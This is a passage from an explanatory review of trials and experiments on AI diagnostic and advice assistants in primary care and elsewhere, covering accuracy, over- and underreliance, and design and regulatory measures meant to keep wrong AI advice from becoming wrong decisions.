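In all these experiments, the physicians worked from written cases or exam questions that already contained the relevant facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians had to obtain the facts themselves. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 of these, a voice assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. In the other 120, the doctors had no assistance and could not look anything up.

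The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, one of them was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was right in 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer on average. Because the comparison group had no reference material, the benefit over ordinary practice is probably smaller than the benefit measured here. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

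To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background during unassisted consultations and counted how often doctors made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden.

When doctors could see the model's wrong suggestions, their answers matched them 57% of the time. Some of those matches may not have been caused by the suggestions, because doctors and models often make the same mistakes independently. The trial therefore also measured how often doctors' answers matched wrong suggestions that were hidden from them. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so it is unclear whether the visible suggestions misled anyone.

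The assistant appeared to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 44 points higher with it, and to do harm on the easiest quarter, where accuracy was 8 points lower. Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. A case counted as hard if the unassisted doctors did badly on it, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. If those doctors did badly by chance, the case would still count as hard, and the assisted doctors would seem to do much better.

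### Use with real patients

Even studies with real patients often don't measure the patients' health. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (October 2026) covered 11 studies, and only five reported any patient outcomes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured time and satisfaction at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. Patients in two of the three groups first talked to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

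Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without help from staff and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7%. The specialists needed about 15 seconds to read a report. Patients who used the chatbot spent longer in total because they had already talked to it for about three and a half minutes, but they rated the ease of communication with the specialist higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

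Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists copied the chatbot's conclusions. Software could not distinguish the notes on patients who had used the chatbot from the notes on those who had not. The researchers overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence against direct copying. The method could not detect a specialist copying a diagnosis she would have reached anyway, and it could miss occasional copying of a wrong one. The result does suggest that the chatbot made little overall difference to diagnosis or treatment. The trial did not measure whether patients recovered sooner or suffered fewer mistakes.

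*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of decisions more directly, at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients where there is no physician, received the advice. A health worker examined each patient and drafted a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. Patients with relevant symptoms also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

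The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the model's feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the feedback, health workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more illness.

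The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones, like members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but the laboratory tests do not depend on opinion. Because the physicians treated every patient themselves, the study could not measure whether the model's advice affected patients' health.

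### Treatment failure in Kenyan clinics

Only one trial in this section measured whether the advice affected patients' health. It took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians. Penda had already used an earlier version of AI Consult, its assistant, that gave feedback only on request, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

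The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI covered about 40,000 visits and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when clinicians had a newer version of the assistant. But the researchers judged the errors from the records, and the Nigerian trial shows that records can improve without care improving. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same clinics in 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In another 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final notes fully removed.

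*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from April to July 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because officers would use what they had learned from the assistant even when treating patients without it. For one group, GPT-4o checked the record as the officer typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

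The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. With or without the adjustment, the difference could be due to chance.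 The researchers estimate that the assistant's true effect is between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients.

Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes, but officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Antibiotic costs were about 15 cents lower per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents.

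The assistant may have done little for patients partly because officers often did not take its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red signal and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. The officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of these responses were probably failures to follow it. Underreliance may have been the larger problem here, although experiments on physicians have mostly looked for overreliance.

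Failures were also rare, which made a benefit hard to detect. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and few interventions in primary care halve bad outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

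## Designs that keep wrong advice from becoming a wrong decision

A useful design raises the resistance rate to wrong advice without lowering the adoption rate for correct advice too much, and it fits into the time a clinician has. In the Kenyan clinics, a warning that made officers more cautious would have been the wrong remedy because they already followed too little of the correct advice. Designers can act before the model answers, in the answer itself, or after the user has read it.

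### Letting a calculator supply the number

Chat models state risks poorly and sometimes add up scores wrongly, so one remedy is to leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. In MedCalc-Bench, a test built on 55 medical calculators, a model reads a patient description and has to work out the result. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 34.8% when models received only the question, and 61% to 74% with specialised methods such as letting the model run code. It argues that models should be given the calculator, since physicians don't memorise these formulas either. It also lists more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, including wrong coefficients in formulas for kidney and liver disease, so a hospital has to check the calculator as well as the model.

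*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a system in which the model only extracts values from a patient's notes and separate software computes the score. Correct software still gives a wrong score if the model misreads the notes. The system records both steps, so a doctor who doubts a score can see whether the model misread a blood pressure or the formula was wrong.

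Notes also omit findings. In *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a model marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. Software then calculated which scores were still possible and prompted only for missing values that could change the patient's risk group. The man in the pneumonia case gets one CURB-65 point for his age. If his note records normal breathing, blood pressure and mental state but omits his blood urea, his score could be 1 or 2. Those scores fall in different risk groups, so the software would prompt for the urea result. If he already had three points, he would be in the highest risk group whatever the missing values were, so the software would not prompt for any.

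The test used 1,200 invented emergency notes and six common scores, and a program answered the questions in place of a clinician. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, read the notes for the first three methods in the table.

| Method | Right risk group | Questions per case | Risk group too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every missing value | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only for values that could change the group | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
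| Treat missing values as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 does everything | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Treating missing values as normal put about one patient in twelve in a group that was too low. That rate depends on how often notes lack a decisive fact. Half of the invented notes lacked one, which is close to the 48% that Vera Zúñiga found among 584 published case reports.

Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as the software when the simulated clinician answered perfectly. When the clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the model's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the software, and in 2.7% of cases the model answered before it had enough information. But on messier notes, it beat the software paired with the small model. The software's main advantage is that it never commits to a risk group too early. Nobody used either system to make a decision, so the study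 measures errors in the advice, not how much people rely on it.

A validated predictive model could supply the number in the same way, and the chat model could explain it. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a critical care system that gives a chat model the predicted risk along with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its input variables. The chat model might then write that raised urea contributed four percentage points to the man's 12% risk. It can report how the predictive model reached its number instead of coming up with its own reasons, but SHAP values do not show that lowering his urea would lower his risk. Yeh and colleagues call the added value of such combinations uncertain, but no trial is needed to show that the doctor gets a number she can compare with her own threshold.

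### Clarifying questions

Members of the public often leave out symptoms, so a chat model that asks questions before it answers should give better advice. But the questions can also change how carefully people read the reply. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who each made three everyday choices with an assistant. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three replies met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a lock they could install but that took two weeks to arrive.

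| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions raised acceptance of correct replies by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13, so people accepted more replies overall but were no better at telling correct from faulty. Participants rejected some correct replies as a matter of taste, so 39% is a poor estimate of underreliance. Those who answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check. They accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else.

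Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of faults in advance, which removed the main benefit of asking questions: in practice, drawing out a symptom the user left out should improve the advice. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would accept fewer faulty replies if the questions prevented more than a quarter of the faults (39/52 is 0.75). A question about the man's blood thinner could easily do that, but one about whether he prefers tablets or a drip probably wouldn't.

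### When the model declines to advise

A model that abstains when it is unsure gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, and abstaining may also affect how they treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The other group always got advice. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

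Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of answers changed to match the advice in the group with abstention and 38% in the group without. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident participants who always received advice gradually followed it less often, although it was never wrong. Those in the group with abstention were no keener on the advice than they had been at the start.

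The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Confident participants reported less effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. Another possible explanation is that the AI annoyed people in the comparison group. When it would have stayed silent for the first group, it recommended that they choose a different option, even if their own was equally good. The researchers found no link between the number of such disagreements and later acceptance of advice, though with so few confident participants they could have missed one.

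The AI in this experiment always gave good advice and abstained at random, so the experiment shows that abstention can reduce underreliance but does not test overreliance. If physicians behave like the confident participants, a hospital whose staff ignore most alerts might get more use out of its alerts by showing fewer.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing conclusions

Developers can also change the answer so that users notice its doubtful parts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 400 American participants and advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong. One group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, according to their token probabilities. A third saw the argument without its conclusion and had to work out the answer. A control group saw the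 ordinary advice.

Each participant answered two hard questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, before and after seeing the advice. The table gives the adoption rate for correct advice and the resistance rate to wrong advice, which includes cases where the person's own answer was also wrong. The last two columns use these rates to estimate how many times in 100 disagreements people would choose well between keeping their answer and switching to the advice.

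| Form of advice | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Good choices if half the advice is right | Good choices if 80% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 55 | 62 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 68 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57 | 54 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting and leaving out the conclusion both clearly made people more likely to reject wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people less likely to accept correct advice, though that could be due to chance. If that effect is real, both designs would help with a model that is right half the time and do harm with one that is right 80% of the time. A hospital can't choose between such designs without knowing how often its model is right when it disagrees with the staff.

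The disclaimer was the only design that improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. I would not put much weight on that result, because the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.04) and came from one of many comparisons.

None of the three designs improved that balance on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, and none made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

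The disclaimer added little time, and highlighting added more. On the bean task, time spent on the advice, relative to time spent on the first answer, was nearly twice as high for people who had to work out the conclusion as for the control group. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence tended to rise more after a bad choice about whether to switch answers than after a good one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Being told that the model often misses drug interactions gives the emergency doctor something specific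 to check, unlike a general warning, which applies equally to every line of the reply.

### Sources and explanations

Blanchard and colleagues report that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is probably because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Sources don't always prevent overreliance either. The dermatology physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer usually followed it.

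The format of an explanation may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The table gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was correct.

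| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Accuracy gain over no AI | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 13 (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw only a diagnosis gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 about as rarely as those who saw its reasoning.

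Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They note that this also removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's errors, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, so the results for wrong advice could be quite different with other cases.

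The ranked list is the more worrying result because radiologists mostly accepted its first entry when that entry was wrong, even though the list resembles the differential diagnosis doctors learn to write. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The list and the reasoning were also about three times as long as the bare diagnosis, which matters to a radiologist with a full worklist.

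### Recording a judgement first

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the model's will notice if the two disagree. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *AI Watchdog* reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing designs reduced the bias. Chappidi and colleagues cite work in which forcing made the bias worse.

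Answering before seeing the advice is not enough to keep people from following wrong advice. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, and the control group still followed wrong advice in 56% of disagreements. Answering first can also reduce accuracy, as it did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Spitzer and colleagues likewise cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians most when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis.

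The order should therefore depend on which error a hospital most wants to avoid. If the model is usually better than the staff, showing its answer first will probably lead to more correct diagnoses. If the hospital wants two opinions that can be checked against each other, the doctor has to form hers first. Forming an opinion first takes time, and people tend to dislike doing it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier findings that stricter forcing led to better decisions but made a system less pleasant to use.

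### Accuracy ratings from three models

Software can also check the advice and show the doctor the result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. It followed the earlier trial in Pakistan that used planted errors. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases.

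Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of the advice on each case. According to the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each generated a confidence score for the advice, and the average score set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three scores were 100%.

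Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the ratings made no difference on the three cases with good advice, they must have added about 15 points on the other three. But the score combines both kinds of case, so it can't show whether an orange light also led some physicians to reject good advice. The plan allotted each physician one session of about 75 minutes, which suggests that reading the ratings didn't take long.

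This is the most encouraging result for physicians so far, though ordinary use would be a harder test because the researchers planted the errors, and a model may spot planted errors more easily than ones it would have made itself. One of the three models rating the advice had also supplied it. If all three are wrong about a drug in the same way, they could give a dangerous recommendation a green light. A trial with the models' own errors would show how often this happens.

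### Feedback on outcomes

Students learned from feedback to distrust a bad assistant, but clinicians seldom get such feedback. A hospital could provide some by phoning patients after sending them home, as researchers did in the Kenyan trial.

However, an individual clinician would learn little from such calls. The Kenyan trial had about 91 patients and two treatment failures per clinical officer, which is too few failures to judge an assistant by, and some of them would have happened anyway. Clinics would have to pool results across many clinicians or occasionally give staff test cases with known answers. Test cases would take a few minutes each and would also let clinics measure adoption and resistance rates.

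### What a human check can catch

Many organisations respond to these problems by requiring a person to approve the model's output. This prevents harm only if that person notices the error and acts on it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had answered no questions later said they had noticed the fault in 50% of faulty replies. Across both groups, participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the fault. At those rates, a check would correct about 38% of faults (0.5 × 0.76). Participants reported what they had noticed only after the researchers had explained the fault, so some may have exaggerated.

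Whether a checker notices an error depends on the information she has. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a recommendation that broke a requirement written in their instructions, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a supporting source. A senior doctor who approves a chat model's plan for the man with pneumonia may see only the model's summary. If the summary omits the blood thinner, the plan will look sound however carefully she reads it, so she needs to read the original record and preferably see the patient.

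She also needs enough time to check each plan. If a proper check takes six minutes and the hospital allows two, she has to approve most plans on trust or reject them without good reason. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study of radiologists in which two of three departments found weighing the AI's results so demanding that they stopped using them in their final judgements. There is also much less reason to use the model if checking its work takes as long as doing the work from scratch.

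It is harder to make checkers willing to disagree. A junior doctor may hesitate to overrule a system that her hospital has bought and that is nearly always right, particularly if she has to give a reason when she rejects its advice but not when she approves it. A hospital could require a short reason in both cases and track how often each checker disagrees. If a checker has approved 1,000 plans in a row, the model may be excellent, or the checker may have stopped reading the plans.

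An organization that requires users to check its chatbot's advice may still be responsible when that advice is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues recount *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Rules on human review

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The weak results of general warnings suggest that awareness alone will not change many decisions. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed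 postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The exemption, on which the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance in January 2026, does not cover software that advises patients. One condition is that professionals can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. However, a physician who reviews the basis of a wrong answer may still accept it.

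Utah is testing a gradual reduction in human review. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and other topical products. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

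Even if the physician finds no serious errors in 100 first-stage prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician catches every serious error. The state could test that assumption by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the review and counting how many the physician stops.
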